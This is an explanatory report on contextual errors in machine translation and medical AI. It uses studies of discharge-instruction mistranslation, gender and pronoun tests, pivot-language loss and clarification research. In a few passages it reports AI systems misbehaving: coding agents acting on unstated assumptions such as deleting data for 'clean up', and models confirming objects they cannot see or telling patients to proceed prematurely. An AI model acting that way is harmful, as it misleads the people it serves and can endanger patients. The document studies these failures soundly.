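# Contextual errors in machine translation and other AI outputs: causes, evidence and human review

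## What contextual errors and proxies are

Machine translation, in which software converts text from one language into another, makes some errors that are hard to notice because the output is a sound sentence and a possible reading of the original. In a well-known case from emergency medicine, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, ran 100 sets of hospital discharge instructions through Google Translate and had bilingual translators turn the results back into English. One instruction told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they could speak with the kidney doctor. In hospital English, to hold a drug is to stop taking it for a while, but the Spanish version came back as "keep the medication" and the Chinese as "keep taking kidney medicine". Khoong told the reporter Linda Carroll that the drug could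 have done further harm to kidneys that were already getting worse. The clinicians who rated the translations classed both as life-threatening.

"Keep" is a good translation of "hold" in many other sentences. A contextual error is an output like this, which reflects a possible reading of the input but the wrong one for the situation, the document or the reader. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to medical AI in general, for outputs that look appropriate on the medical record but are flawed because context is missing or misunderstood. The paper traces such errors to two common causes. Developers train a model in one hospital, region or population and clinics then use it in another, or the training material (medical literature, exam-style questions, narrow tasks) leaves out the complications of real care. It is a position paper and does not measure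 how much each cause contributes.

Some systems no longer mistranslate the kidney instruction. *Harnessing Generative AI to Improve Patient Communication and Reduce Disparities* (Farrell, 2025) describes a later comparison by Khoong's team in which GPT-4 translated "hold the kidney medicine" correctly, while Google Translate rendered it in Russian as "continue the medicine". *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) reports that both tools got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian.

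### Faults that are easy to confuse with it

A missing vocabulary item means the system has no translation for a term. In the 2019 sample, lidocaine, a numbing drug, was translated back from the Chinese as "Ligudane", which suggests that the system had no settled Chinese name for it. The same instruction told the patient to wear lidocaine patches "on for 12 h, off for 12 h", and the Spanish version said to plug the lidocaine in for twelve hours and then turn it off. A longer word list might fix the drug name but not "on" and "off", because the system had words for both and chose the wrong ones.

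Fabricated content has no counterpart in the source text, so a reviewer can catch it by comparing the two texts line by line. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a 2026 article on the Swedish news site Realtid that draws on BBC reporting, says Wikipedia editors restricted several paid translators after finding invented material, including wrong source citations, in their AI-assisted articles. In the "hold" and "keep" example, a reviewer would find a matching word in the source and could miss the error.

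Anyone who reads the target language can see bad grammar, and it may do no harm. One Spanish instruction in the 2019 sample told the patient to seek care for "intense abdominal pain or vomits nausea", and the clinicians still coded it as accurate. Contextual errors tend to read smoothly but have the wrong meaning. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator whom Realtid quotes, says errors have become much harder to spot because AI output now flows and sounds natural.

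Some errors are hard to classify. A clinician in the same sample typed "low back stain" for "low back strain", and Google Translate produced Spanish and Chinese phrases for a patch or spot on the back. Khoong and colleagues note that these phrases accurately translate the English words. This report still counts them as contextual errors, because a reader who knew why the patient had come in would have understood that the clinician meant "strain".

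### How a system produces a translation

Current systems write a translation one small piece at a time. Software first splits the source text into tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. From these the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first piece of the translation. A decoding rule picks one of them, the program appends it to the output, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The loop runs until the rule picks a marker for the end of the text. Write x for the source text and yᵢ for the i-th token of the output. Each step then computes

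q(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x),

the probability of a token given the source text and the output so far. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these terms.

Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding rule, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, usually from the more probable ones. In *Multilingual Contextualization of Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) used greedy decoding for most of their runs, but for one method they sampled 32 candidate translations and used a scoring program to choose one. The most probable wording can be wrong, and under either rule a fact about the patient affects the output only if it changes the probabilities.

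The amount of text that goes in as x has changed most over the past decade. Hindustan Times' *Machine translation is almost a solved problem*, published in December 2024, follows the field from an IBM computer with 250 words and six grammatical rules, through statistical systems in the 1990s, to the neural engine that Google adopted in 2016. Neural systems of that generation usually translated one sentence at a time, without access to what the previous sentence had established. *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019) measured the resulting errors in one such system, trained on six million sentence pairs. Human annotators judged translations of pairs of consecutive sentences from film and television subtitles. In 11% of pairs, at least one translation was bad by itself. In another 7%, both translations were good alone but bad together, so a check of single sentences would have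 missed these errors.

Large language models take in far more. The limit is the context window, the number of tokens a model can process at once, and two of the three small models that Ramos and colleagues adapted had windows of 32,768 tokens, enough for many whole documents. A wide window does not guarantee that the model makes good use of it. One of the two, TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B, had learned mostly from short passages. On whole chapters of Chinese web novels it scored 7.3 on a document-level version of BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. After further training on full documents it scored 37.6, and it also translated recurring terms more consistently. (Both figures are automatic scores, which the same researchers call limited as measures of coherence and reference across sentences.)

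Speed also affects how much text a system receives. The adapted model processed about 392 tokens per second when it translated chunks separately, and about 40 when it translated each chunk together with the chunks before it. An organisation in a hurry therefore has a reason to translate chunks separately. Even if a model can read a whole document, someone has to check how much of it the software at a given hospital or court passes to the model.

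The same probabilities give a way to measure how far a word depends on its surroundings. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) compares the probability of a word with and without the neighbouring sentences C:

P-CXMI = −log [ q(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x) / q(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x, C) ].

If the earlier sentences raise the probability of a feminine pronoun from 0.2 to 0.8, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. A value of zero means that the context made no difference. The researchers computed this value for words in TED talks translated from English into 14 languages, then sorted the words with the highest values into categories by hand.

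### What a translator needs to know

Some of the information a translator needs is document context, which is found elsewhere in the same text, such as the noun a pronoun refers to. Situational context is information from outside the text about who is speaking to whom, where, for what purpose and under which rules. The table lists six kinds of information that a translator needs. The pronoun and politeness examples come from *When Does Translation Require Context?*, and the lidocaine patches example comes from Khoong and colleagues. The legal term comes from Realtid, where the translator Ariella Baltié describes an AI translation she had reviewed. The example of one text for different readers comes from Li and colleagues.

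| Kind of context | Example | Where the information lies |
|---|---|---|
| Word sense | Lidocaine patches "on for 12 h, off for 12 h": worn and removed, or plugged in and switched off | Sentence: the word "patches" decides |
| Pronoun reference | "They look like the stuff we walk around with": Portuguese needs the feminine *elas*, because "they" are tools (*ferramentas*) | Document: the sentence before |
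| Gender and number | "You are ready to go home": Spanish *listo*, *lista*, *listos* or *listas* | Situation: who is being sent home |
| Politeness | "Your niece?": French *votre* or *ta* | Situation: how the speakers stand to each other; document, if an earlier line has already fixed the form |
| Specialist usage | *Le demandeur* in a court paper: "the plaintiff", where the AI translation had "the requester" | Document: the kind of text; situation, if the system receives only an extract |
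| Purpose and reader | Care instructions for a specialist, a trainee or a patient with limited health literacy | Situation |

The 2021 analysis found other kinds that depend on the document. English has one simple past tense where Spanish has several forms, so translating "they made his silly outfits" means choosing between a habit and a single event. An English sentence can end at "I don't", but Turkish has to repeat the verb. A name or term should also keep the same translation throughout a text. Such errors occur in clinics as well as in test sets. MedBound Times' *AI translation is Replacing Interpreters in GP Care*, an article about a review of general-practice studies, lists pronouns, numbers and gender among the things Google Translate misinterpreted.

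"Hold the kidney medicine" fits more than one row. The rest of the sentence ("until you speak with your doctor") gives a hint about the meaning, and medical usage gives a stronger one. The patient's failing kidneys would have settled it, but the note may not have mentioned them. Longer inputs help with the first two kinds of context, but they help with the third only if someone has written it down.

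In a recent example from outside translation, *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested how language models answered patients' questions in the middle of a medical procedure when given progressively more written material. The models often confirmed objects they could not see ("Yes, that is tape") or told the patient to go on when nothing in the exchange showed that the current step was complete. More material reduced errors overall, but adding the written procedure also seemed to move more answers into the category of premature advice, according to the language model that graded them. The written procedure described the next step but not whether this patient had finished the last one. Failures to establish the patient's actual state made up roughly a third of the errors, and plain medical and procedural mistakes were the largest single source.

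Specifying a text's purpose and reader is harder than it looks, even when the patient is there to ask. In the project Farrell described, 20 patients compared original discharge instructions with simpler versions by GPT-4. Some preferred the simpler wording and others wanted more medical detail, depending on the topic.

### Four places where a proxy enters

No one can measure whether each of millions of texts suits its reader and occasion, so developers use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the quality they want.

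One proxy is the training target. Developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the tokens of existing human translations. A model can do this well and still write "keep" where "hold" is correct, if translators wrote "keep" in most sentences. According to Realtid, François Yvon of the French research centre CNRS makes the more general point that what is probably right is different from what is right.

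A surface cue is a feature of the input that often accompanies the right answer but does not make it right. A system follows such a cue when it gives "the doctor" a masculine form, whatever the doctor's gender, because masculine forms were common in its training texts. Li and colleagues see it as a general weakness that medical models work mainly from statistical correlations in their training data. A model learns to use such cues as proxies during training, without its developers choosing them, and a proxy may go unnoticed until it leads to a wrong answer.

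An automatic score is a number that software computes to stand for a translation's quality. In an account of research on AI-translated discharge instructions from CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, one researcher gives the example of "take with food" becoming "do not take with food", which may still score acceptably because most of the words are the same.

The fourth proxy, the recorded label, occurs in systems that predict rather than translate. If a program is meant to find the sickest patients but is trained on the cost of their care, it will rank a sick person who could not get care as healthy.

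Proxies can also reinforce one another. Ramos and colleagues used scoring software from the COMET family to filter out weak training documents, to choose among candidate translations in one of their methods, and to grade the results. They warn that selecting by such scores may miss document-level quality. If a score fails to detect some kind of contextual error, a system built this way can learn from texts that contain the error, prefer outputs that contain it, and receive good marks for those outputs.

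### Kinds of evidence

Research on these errors takes several forms, and a figure from one rarely answers the question studied in another. Theorists can use the token-by-token procedure to derive the conditions under which a probable wording is wrong, but not how often this happens. Controlled tests examine real systems. In a contrastive test, the items differ only in the context that determines the right output, so a system that treats them alike has not used that context. But researchers pick these items because they are difficult, so failure rates on them do not apply to ordinary documents. Studies of automatic scores compare them with human judgements of the same translations, so their conclusions depend on the quality of those judgements.

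Expert reviewers can examine the texts that people would actually use and grade errors by the harm they might cause. The results depend heavily on which texts are sampled. Khoong and colleagues used real discharge notes but deliberately included extra ones with medication changes, so their error rates do not represent typical clinic notes. They also had no human translations for comparison. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* used instructions that staff wrote for the study, and the hospital's own medical translators found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese versions. That result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than finding no harmful errors in notes from a busy shift. Neither study followed patients after discharge, so both measured potential rather than actual harm.

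Case reports provide the most direct evidence of actual harm but are the least useful for estimating how often it occurs. In TRT World's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, written in the months after ChatGPT's release, the head of a translators' collective reports a colleague's estimate that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had run into problems from machine translation. A policy analyst quoted in the article says it is unclear how widely such tools are used in US immigration processing. The estimate shows that the problem recurs in one translator's caseload, but it cannot be used to calculate the share of all asylum cases affected.

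Audits of deployed systems examine many outputs or decisions and can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, such as a higher error rate for one group of people. Auditors without access to the training data or the system's internal workings usually have to infer the cause. Experiments on reviewers test whether people who check the output notice the error. Researchers can isolate the effect of machine output on judgement by randomly assigning people to work with or without it, though participants who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than a clerk would at the end of a shift.

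## Theory: why the likeliest output can be the wrong one

Speakers leave out what they expect the listener to fill in. This keeps language short but makes it harder for software to interpret, as *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes, and it is one reason why a single source sentence can have several valid translations. A nurse who writes "hold the medicine" does not add that she works in a hospital. How probable each translation is then depends on how probable each possible situation is:

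p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Here x is the source text, y is a candidate translation and c is a situation in which someone might have written x. p(c | x) is the probability of that situation given only the text, and p(y | x, c) is the probability of the translation given both the text and the situation. Σ_c means that we add up the products over all possible situations. The left-hand side is therefore a weighted average, so a translation that is almost certain in an unlikely situation can still have a low probability overall.

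The equation follows from the rules of probability and doesn't describe how a model works internally. The model computes only the left-hand side, one token at a time. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses a version in which c is the task the user has in mind. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), c is a clarification, a short note that settles something the question leaves open. Hou, Liu and colleagues have a language model generate several clarifications and answer the question with each one attached, then average the results.

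### The medicine example in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a system receives only the words "hold the medicine" and gives a clinical setting a probability of 0.1, because most uses of "hold" in its training text come from elsewhere. Suppose also that "pause" is the right sense in 97% of clinical uses and 5% of others. Then

p("pause" | x) = 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.097 + 0.045 = 0.142.

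If "keep" has all the remaining probability, its probability is 0.858. Greedy decoding picks "keep" every time, while sampling would produce "pause" about once in seven attempts. If the system is told that the words come from a hospital note, the probability of the clinical setting becomes 1, the second product becomes zero, and "pause" becomes the likeliest output, with a probability of 0.97.

With these figures, "pause" becomes more likely than "keep" once the probability of a clinical setting reaches about 0.49. Neighbouring words can provide much of the evidence needed to reach that level. Suppose the note continues "until you speak with your doctor", a continuation twenty times as common in clinical settings as in others. The odds of a clinical setting then rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 0.69, and the probability of "pause" is about 0.68.

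The 0.1 also reflects the mix of texts in training, which may be very different from the mix the software handles in use. In a hospital that translates only discharge notes, the true probability of a clinical setting is close to 1. A one-line label on the input could prevent this error if the system uses it.

### A limit that capability does not remove

Labels help only when someone knows what to write on them. Suppose that, of all the texts with exactly the same wording, 70% come from situation A and 30% from situation B, and that each situation needs a different translation. The system sees the same input in both cases and must give one output. Let r be the share of cases in which it gives the translation that suits A. It errs in A whenever it gives B's translation, and in B whenever it gives A's, so its error rate is

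0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r = 0.7 − 0.4r.

Since r cannot exceed 1, the rate cannot fall below 0.3. The system reaches that minimum by always giving A's translation. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities (r = 0.7), it errs 42% of the time. Even a better model that has learned the 70 to 30 split cannot determine which case applies. *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives the example of "I love language", which in Hebrew needs a verb form that shows the speaker's gender. A translator with only that sentence, human or machine, has to add information that the English does not contain.

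When the overall error rate is as low as it can be, all the errors fall on people in situation B. If that rate is 30%, the output is wrong for everyone in situation B and right for everyone else.

The most likely translation may also be the more dangerous one. Suppose the patient must stop the drug in case B, and a wrong "keep" does ten times as much harm as a wrong "pause". Always writing "keep" then causes an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm per text, while always writing "pause" causes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, even though it is wrong more than twice as often. Training a model only to predict human translations does not take harm into account, so it does not favor the safer policy.

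### Missing context and unused context

The limit applies to errors from missing context, where nothing in the input distinguishes the possible situations. Hou and colleagues contrast the questions "What is 2+3?" and "Who is the president of this country?" More training could fix a model that fails at the sum, but it could not reveal which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues likewise argue that even a model with enough data to answer any question correctly lacks information when the user types too little. Such gaps are common. An earlier count cited by Kirchhof and colleagues found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries.

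The limit does not apply when the input contains enough context to determine the right output but the system fails to use it. *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (2023) describes an older case in which an English sentence about a female doctor became a Spanish sentence about a male one. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives a subtler example, "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made." German needs *sie* if "it" is the shovel and *er* if it is the rake. A reader can infer that it is the rake because people avoid poorly made tools. Better training can reduce such errors, in principle to zero.

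Research on gender in translation similarly distinguishes sentences that state the gender from sentences that leave it open. According to *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023), most of that research had dealt with the first kind, although the second is common in real text. A system's high score on the first kind is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles the second.

Hou and colleagues also measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the open situation. They use entropy, written H, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the possible outputs:

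H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E_C[H(Y | X, C)]

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that a clarification removes on average, and the second is what remains afterwards. An even choice between two outputs has an entropy of one bit. The invented medicine example starts with 0.59 bits, of which 0.31 come from not knowing the setting and 0.28 would remain once the setting is known. In practice the method counts only the clarifications that the model generates. If the model never generates "this is a hospital note", the measured ambiguity will be too low.

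Whether context counts as missing also depends on how much of a document the software passes to the model. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly observe that the usual distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty does not hold in conversation, because uncertainty that seems irreducible at one moment disappears when the user answers a question.

### Ways around the limit

The calculation assumed one fixed input and one output, which is how most translation tools work. Michal Měchura told Hesse, in *In conversation with Michal Měchura*, that this gives the false impression that one correct translation always exists. His own tool, Fairslator, instead looks for details that the source leaves open but the target language must specify. For "you are here", it asks whether "you" is one person or several, and whether the tone is casual or polite. The answer becomes part of the input, so the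 70 and 30 become close to 100 and 0. In *Interactive-Chain-Prompting* (2023), a language model wrote such questions itself before translating into French.

A translation system can give both readings instead of choosing one. Since 2018 Google Translate has shown two Spanish versions of "I am a doctor", one for a man and one for a woman, as Fairslator's *Google Translate versus gender bias* describes, though it does this only for some queries and a handful of language pairs. Leaving the choice to the reader works when the reader knows which meaning is intended and can tell the versions apart. Both are hard for a patient reading two contradictory instructions about a kidney drug.

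Sometimes the missing information is available outside the text and only has to be added to it. *Filling Gender & Number Gaps* added short hints about the speaker and audience to each sentence, which raised BLEU, a word-overlap score, by up to 2.3 points, provided the hints were correct.

Kirchhof and colleagues warn that asking too many questions will drive the user away, and that the user may not know the answer. A patient who pastes "hold the medicine" into a phone cannot say which sense the doctor meant. The clinician could answer the same question in a few seconds before sending the note.

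A system must also be able to produce a second reading in order to offer it. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with information about only one film has no basis for asking which is meant, though the question is still ambiguous. To estimate which answers a model has available, they prompt it to list candidates, write a more specific question for each, and answer those questions afresh. They keep the candidates that the model reliably gives again. On a standard set of ambiguous questions, larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing them all.

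### How surface cues fill the gap

When a system neither asks for clarification nor offers alternatives, its output depends on whatever evidence about the situation the text contains. Some of that evidence is nearly conclusive. In the subtitles used in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, "your honour" or "sir" called for the polite form of "you", and "mom" or "dude" for the familiar one. An occupation is much weaker evidence about gender. "The doctor helps the nurse" doesn't state either person's gender, but a German translation normally has to choose between the masculine *Arzt* and the feminine *Ärztin* for the doctor, and between *Krankenpfleger* and *Krankenschwester* for the nurse.

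Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable form, exaggerates patterns in the training text. If 70% of the doctors in that text are men and the system has no other evidence of a doctor's gender, it produces a male doctor in 100% of those cases.

Newer systems still show the pattern. *ConGA* (2026) tested two translation systems based on language models and found that both usually chose masculine forms, with high confidence, for people whose gender the English left open. A reviewer who uses the model's probabilities to find doubtful passages will therefore miss these choices. Besides occupations, personal names and ways of speaking also triggered gender stereotypes in earlier work cited by *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025).

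A cue can even outweigh information in the sentence, as with the female doctor who was translated into Spanish as a man. Better training could prevent this kind of error, because the context was available but unused. If the text doesn't indicate a doctor's gender, training cannot supply it, though it can stop the system from treating a guess as a certainty.

### What disappears on the way through English

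Some systems lose context during translation. When developers have little text available in both languages, such as Bulgarian and French, the system may translate through a third language, called the pivot, which is usually English. In an example from *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a woman says "I am happy" in Bulgarian with a feminine adjective, and Google Translate renders it in French as *Je suis heureux*, the masculine form. The system probably translated the sentence through English, where "happy" has no gender.

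The second step receives only the English, which is the same for two different Bulgarian sentences, one from a woman and one from a man. The limit therefore now applies to a fact that the original stated. Number and politeness can be lost in the same way. A French doctor's *vous* to an adult patient becomes "you", and a system translating that into German must choose among *du*, *ihr* and *Sie*, although the English doesn't show whether the doctor was addressing one person or several, or how formally. Měchura's *A Taxonomy of Bias-Causing Ambiguities in Machine Translation* groups such gaps under the same three properties of gender, number and formality.

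In *Gender Lost In Translation*, Cabrera and Niehues (2023) measured the loss of gender by training small models on TED talks and testing them on 278 sentences in French and Italian, two languages that were never paired in the training data. Each sentence contained enough information to determine the gender. The table gives results for words that describe the speaker, as in "I felt alienated", from the model variant they examined most closely.

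| Pivot language | Correct feminine forms | Correct masculine forms |
|---|---|---|
| English | 19.2% | 48.7% |
| German | 18.4% | 49.8% |
| Spanish | 29.4% | 45.7% |

The percentages are low partly because any other wording, even a good synonym, counted as a miss. Spanish marks gender on adjectives more often than German does, which may be why Spanish helped women speakers and German did not. When the English-trained model translated directly, without writing out an English version, it got only 20.2% of the feminine forms right. The speaker's gender was in the input, but the model mostly did not use it, so the English pivot explains only a small part of the failure in this system.

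Keeping the original beside the English version restores information lost in the English. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) tested this with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The Polish translation of a Czech passage whose verbs show the speaker's gender got all of those verbs right. Across 200 comparisons, however, readers did not clearly prefer translations made with the extra English step, and the researchers went back to translating directly.

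### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

None of this depends on whether a system understands what it translates. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot. They define form as the observable side of language (marks, bytes, sounds) and meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use those expressions to convey. An expression's conventional meaning stays constant whenever people use it. A listener recovers that conventional meaning, then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to work out the intent. "Hold the medicine" can be misread at this last step, since English allows both senses and the nurse intended one.

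In their best-known illustration, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and finally cuts in and poses as one of the two. It handles small talk well. When the other person describes a coconut catapult she has designed, it gets by with vague praise. Then a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything outside the messages. In a second example, a model that learned only from Java code, without seeing any program's inputs and outputs, would have no way to learn what running the code does.

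*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that Bender and Koller's conclusion follows from their definition of meaning. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a system that sees only language lacks it, whatever the system can do. The paper adds that the octopus story, used as a test, has much the same drawbacks as the Turing test. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the part of Bender and Koller's argument that predicts behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024) restates that prediction in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, writing that shallow understanding would have to become apparent once the questions were complicated enough.

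Another reply is that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story allows. What people write about sticks and bears reflects what sticks and bears are like, so a model trained on text may recover some of that structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points to evidence that the internal representations of text models and image models match closely after a simple linear transformation, and treats this as implicit grounding. This is probably the strongest empirical reply, but similar structure does not show that a model knows which object a word refers to. If researchers fit the transformation on matched words and pictures, those pairs supply the link that Bender and Koller say is absent from text.

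Bender and Koller also exempt from their argument training data that goes beyond form, such as text paired with images or with labels for how two passages relate. A human translation arguably belongs with these exceptions, because the system learns from it that two expressions mean the same thing. Many current models also learn from pictures and from people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller accept that if systems trained on separate texts in two languages ever matched those trained on translations, accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding.

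In 2019 Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Few chatbot users in 2026 would expect such an answer. This progress counts against the expectation that systems trained mostly on text must soon fail obviously on practical requests. It does not settle whether the systems understand in Bender and Koller's sense, because they are no longer trained on form alone and the definition does not rest on performance. For someone choosing a translation tool, the question matters less than it may seem, because a system with perfect understanding would still be wrong 30% of the time in the example above.

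### Does AI fail to recognise context?

The common claim that AI "cannot recognise context" is false as a general statement if it means that systems cannot use context in their input. GPT-4's handling of the kidney instruction is one counterexample, and controlled tests measure how reliably models use such context. If the claim means that systems cannot recover facts absent from the input, it is true of human translators as well. Slator's *Bias in Machine Translation* goes slightly too far when it claims that no AI can ever guess a meaning that has left no trace in the text. If the odds between two meanings are 70 to 30, a system that picks the likelier one will be right most of the time, although it cannot identify which of its guesses are wrong.

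A better-supported complaint is that systems seldom act on their uncertainty. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models correctly flagged a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%, when asked whether each was ambiguous, but when simply given the question, they nearly always answered it. Models from the Claude family asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

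The recognition figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 were among the newest). Still, studies of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, have found similar problems. *ClarEval* (2026) found that when coding agents had a single turn to respond to an ambiguous instruction, their most common failure was to act on a likely assumption without mentioning it, for example by treating "clean up" as an order to delete rows with missing values. *LHAW* (2026) concludes that current agents lack robust ways to notice missing information and to judge when a question is worth the interruption.

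More context can make this worse. When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose but clarifying questions became even rarer, although the passages could not show which meaning the user intended. A hospital that attaches more of the patient's record may similarly get fewer errors overall but less warning about those that remain.

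## Controlled tests: do systems use the context they are given?

Contrastive tests measure how often a system ignores context that is present in its input, the kind of error that better training can reduce. A typical item comes from a set that Bawden and colleagues wrote by hand in 2018 for English into French. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, used the same set on newer models. The English begins "It's been a while since I last went to the river" and continues "It feels great to finally see it." The system receives a French translation of the opening sentence and has to choose between two translations of the other one:

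- *C'est chouette de la voir enfin.*
- *C'est chouette de le voir enfin.*

French has two common words for "river", and "it" has to be translated as *la* after the feminine *rivière* and as *le* after the masculine *fleuve*. The set includes both cases, so a system that ignores the French context will give the same answer both times and score 50%, however strongly it is biased towards one pronoun. Each group also has two items with a looser translation of the noun, such as *piscine* (swimming pool, feminine) or *cinéma* (masculine). The pronoun still has to agree with the noun used in the translation, so a system can't reliably choose it from the usual French for "river" alone.

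### Pronouns and repeated words since 2018

Bawden and colleagues wrote 200 items of this kind and another 200 about word choice. In one of the word-choice items, "And then the attack took place" is followed by "A truly terrible attack". If the French translation uses *attaque* in the first sentence, it should repeat the word in the second rather than switch to *assaut*. In the same year, Müller and colleagues published a much larger pronoun set for English into German. In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues published a gender test built from English sentences in which a pronoun shows whether, for example, a doctor is a man or a woman.

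The systems of that period did poorly. According to scores collected by Ataee and colleagues, Bawden's own system chose correctly on 72% of the pronoun items and 57% of the word-choice items. The best approach in a 2020 comparison, which simply joined the two sentences, reached 82% on pronouns and 55% on word choice, the latter barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Ataee and colleagues then tested 12 language models from the GPT, Llama, Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek-R1 families. They used half of the items to write their prompts and kept the other half for the final test. They also showed every item twice, with the two options reversed the second time, which exposed models that chose an option by its position. When told to reason step by step, Llama 3.2 picked the same position almost every time and scored exactly 50%.

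The table compares results on the final test items for a plain request and a request to reason step by step. It also includes NLLB-200, an older type of translation system that doesn't take instructions, for comparison.

| Model | Pronouns, plain | Pronouns, step by step | Word choice, plain | Word choice, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 88% | 92% | 91% |
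| GPT-4-turbo | 88% | 84% | 92% | 94% |
| Phi-4 | 92% | 87% | 91% | 92% |
| NLLB-200 | 64% | – | 54% | – |

The large improvement is over NLLB-200 and the systems of 2018 to 2020, and it does not depend on reasoning. The effect of step-by-step instructions is much less clear than the paper's title suggests. With these instructions, GPT-4o gained five points on pronouns, while the other three models in the table lost between four and seven. The final test had 100 items, so five points is about five items. GPT-4o also gained and GPT-4 also lost on the half of the items used for writing the prompts, so those two differences are probably real.

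The instructions also helped the model a good deal by telling it to find the words in the first English line that the pronoun refers to, which is most of the solution. Nobody gives a translation system that hint in ordinary use, and Ataee and colleagues accept that a practical version would first have to find the places in a document where reasoning is worthwhile.

Choosing between two finished sentences is also easier than writing one. When the models had to translate the second sentence themselves, step-by-step instructions raised GPT-4o's BLEU score from 49 to 54 but left its COMET score at 0.91. Neither score measures how many pronouns were correct, since both respond to every difference in wording and the pronoun is a single short word. Across the 12 models, those that translated pronoun items best without reasoning tended to gain most from it, which Ataee and colleagues call a "wise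 get wiser" effect. GPT-4 fits this pattern poorly, since it had the best score without reasoning on the pronoun choices in the final test and lost the most with it.

All these models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. The items have also been public since 2018, so some models' training data may have included them.

### What happens when the context is wrong

A system may also improve when it receives context, even if it doesn't use the content. Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) describe a 2020 dispute about this in *OpenWHO*. Some researchers argued that the component that read the surrounding text in older neural systems acted as a "noise generator", which made the system more robust during training, and that what the text said hardly mattered.

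A simple way to test whether a model uses context is to supply the wrong context on purpose. If it translates just as well with random sentences in front of the text, it was not using the real ones. In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2025) ran this test on nine language models, some of them specialised in translation, and on two systems of the older type. They tested each with the correct context, an altered version and random text. They separately estimated how much the relevant part of the context contributed to each translation.

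The language models translated documents better overall than the older systems, but they were no better at translating pronouns. Better document translation is therefore not good evidence that a model keeps track of who or what a pronoun refers to. Mohammed and Niculae recommend further training that focuses on the relevant parts of the context.

This seems to contradict the scores of around 90% in the table above. The choice of models may be part of the explanation, as Merx and colleagues take the study to show that smaller models in particular make little use of context. The tasks also differ, because a choice between *la* and *le* identifies the pronoun as the problem, while a model translating a page has to detect the problem without that cue.

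Models can also use context that they should ignore. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five models to fill the gap in 360 English sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The models could choose only a masculine or a feminine pronoun, and nothing in the sentence favours either. The researchers then added a preceding sentence in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her car" or "his car" will be ready in the morning. That pronoun refers to the customer and does not indicate the mechanic's gender.

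The extra sentence still changed the answers. In most of the models, the customer's pronoun predicted the choice better than anything else Kumar and colleagues measured, including how strongly people associate the job with women. The models tended to repeat the gender they had just read, and a feminine pronoun affected them more than a masculine one. Without the extra sentence, GPT-OSS 20B showed almost no overall preference for either gender, so it would have seemed close to unbiased in a test on single sentences, yet it was among the models that the extra sentence affected most.

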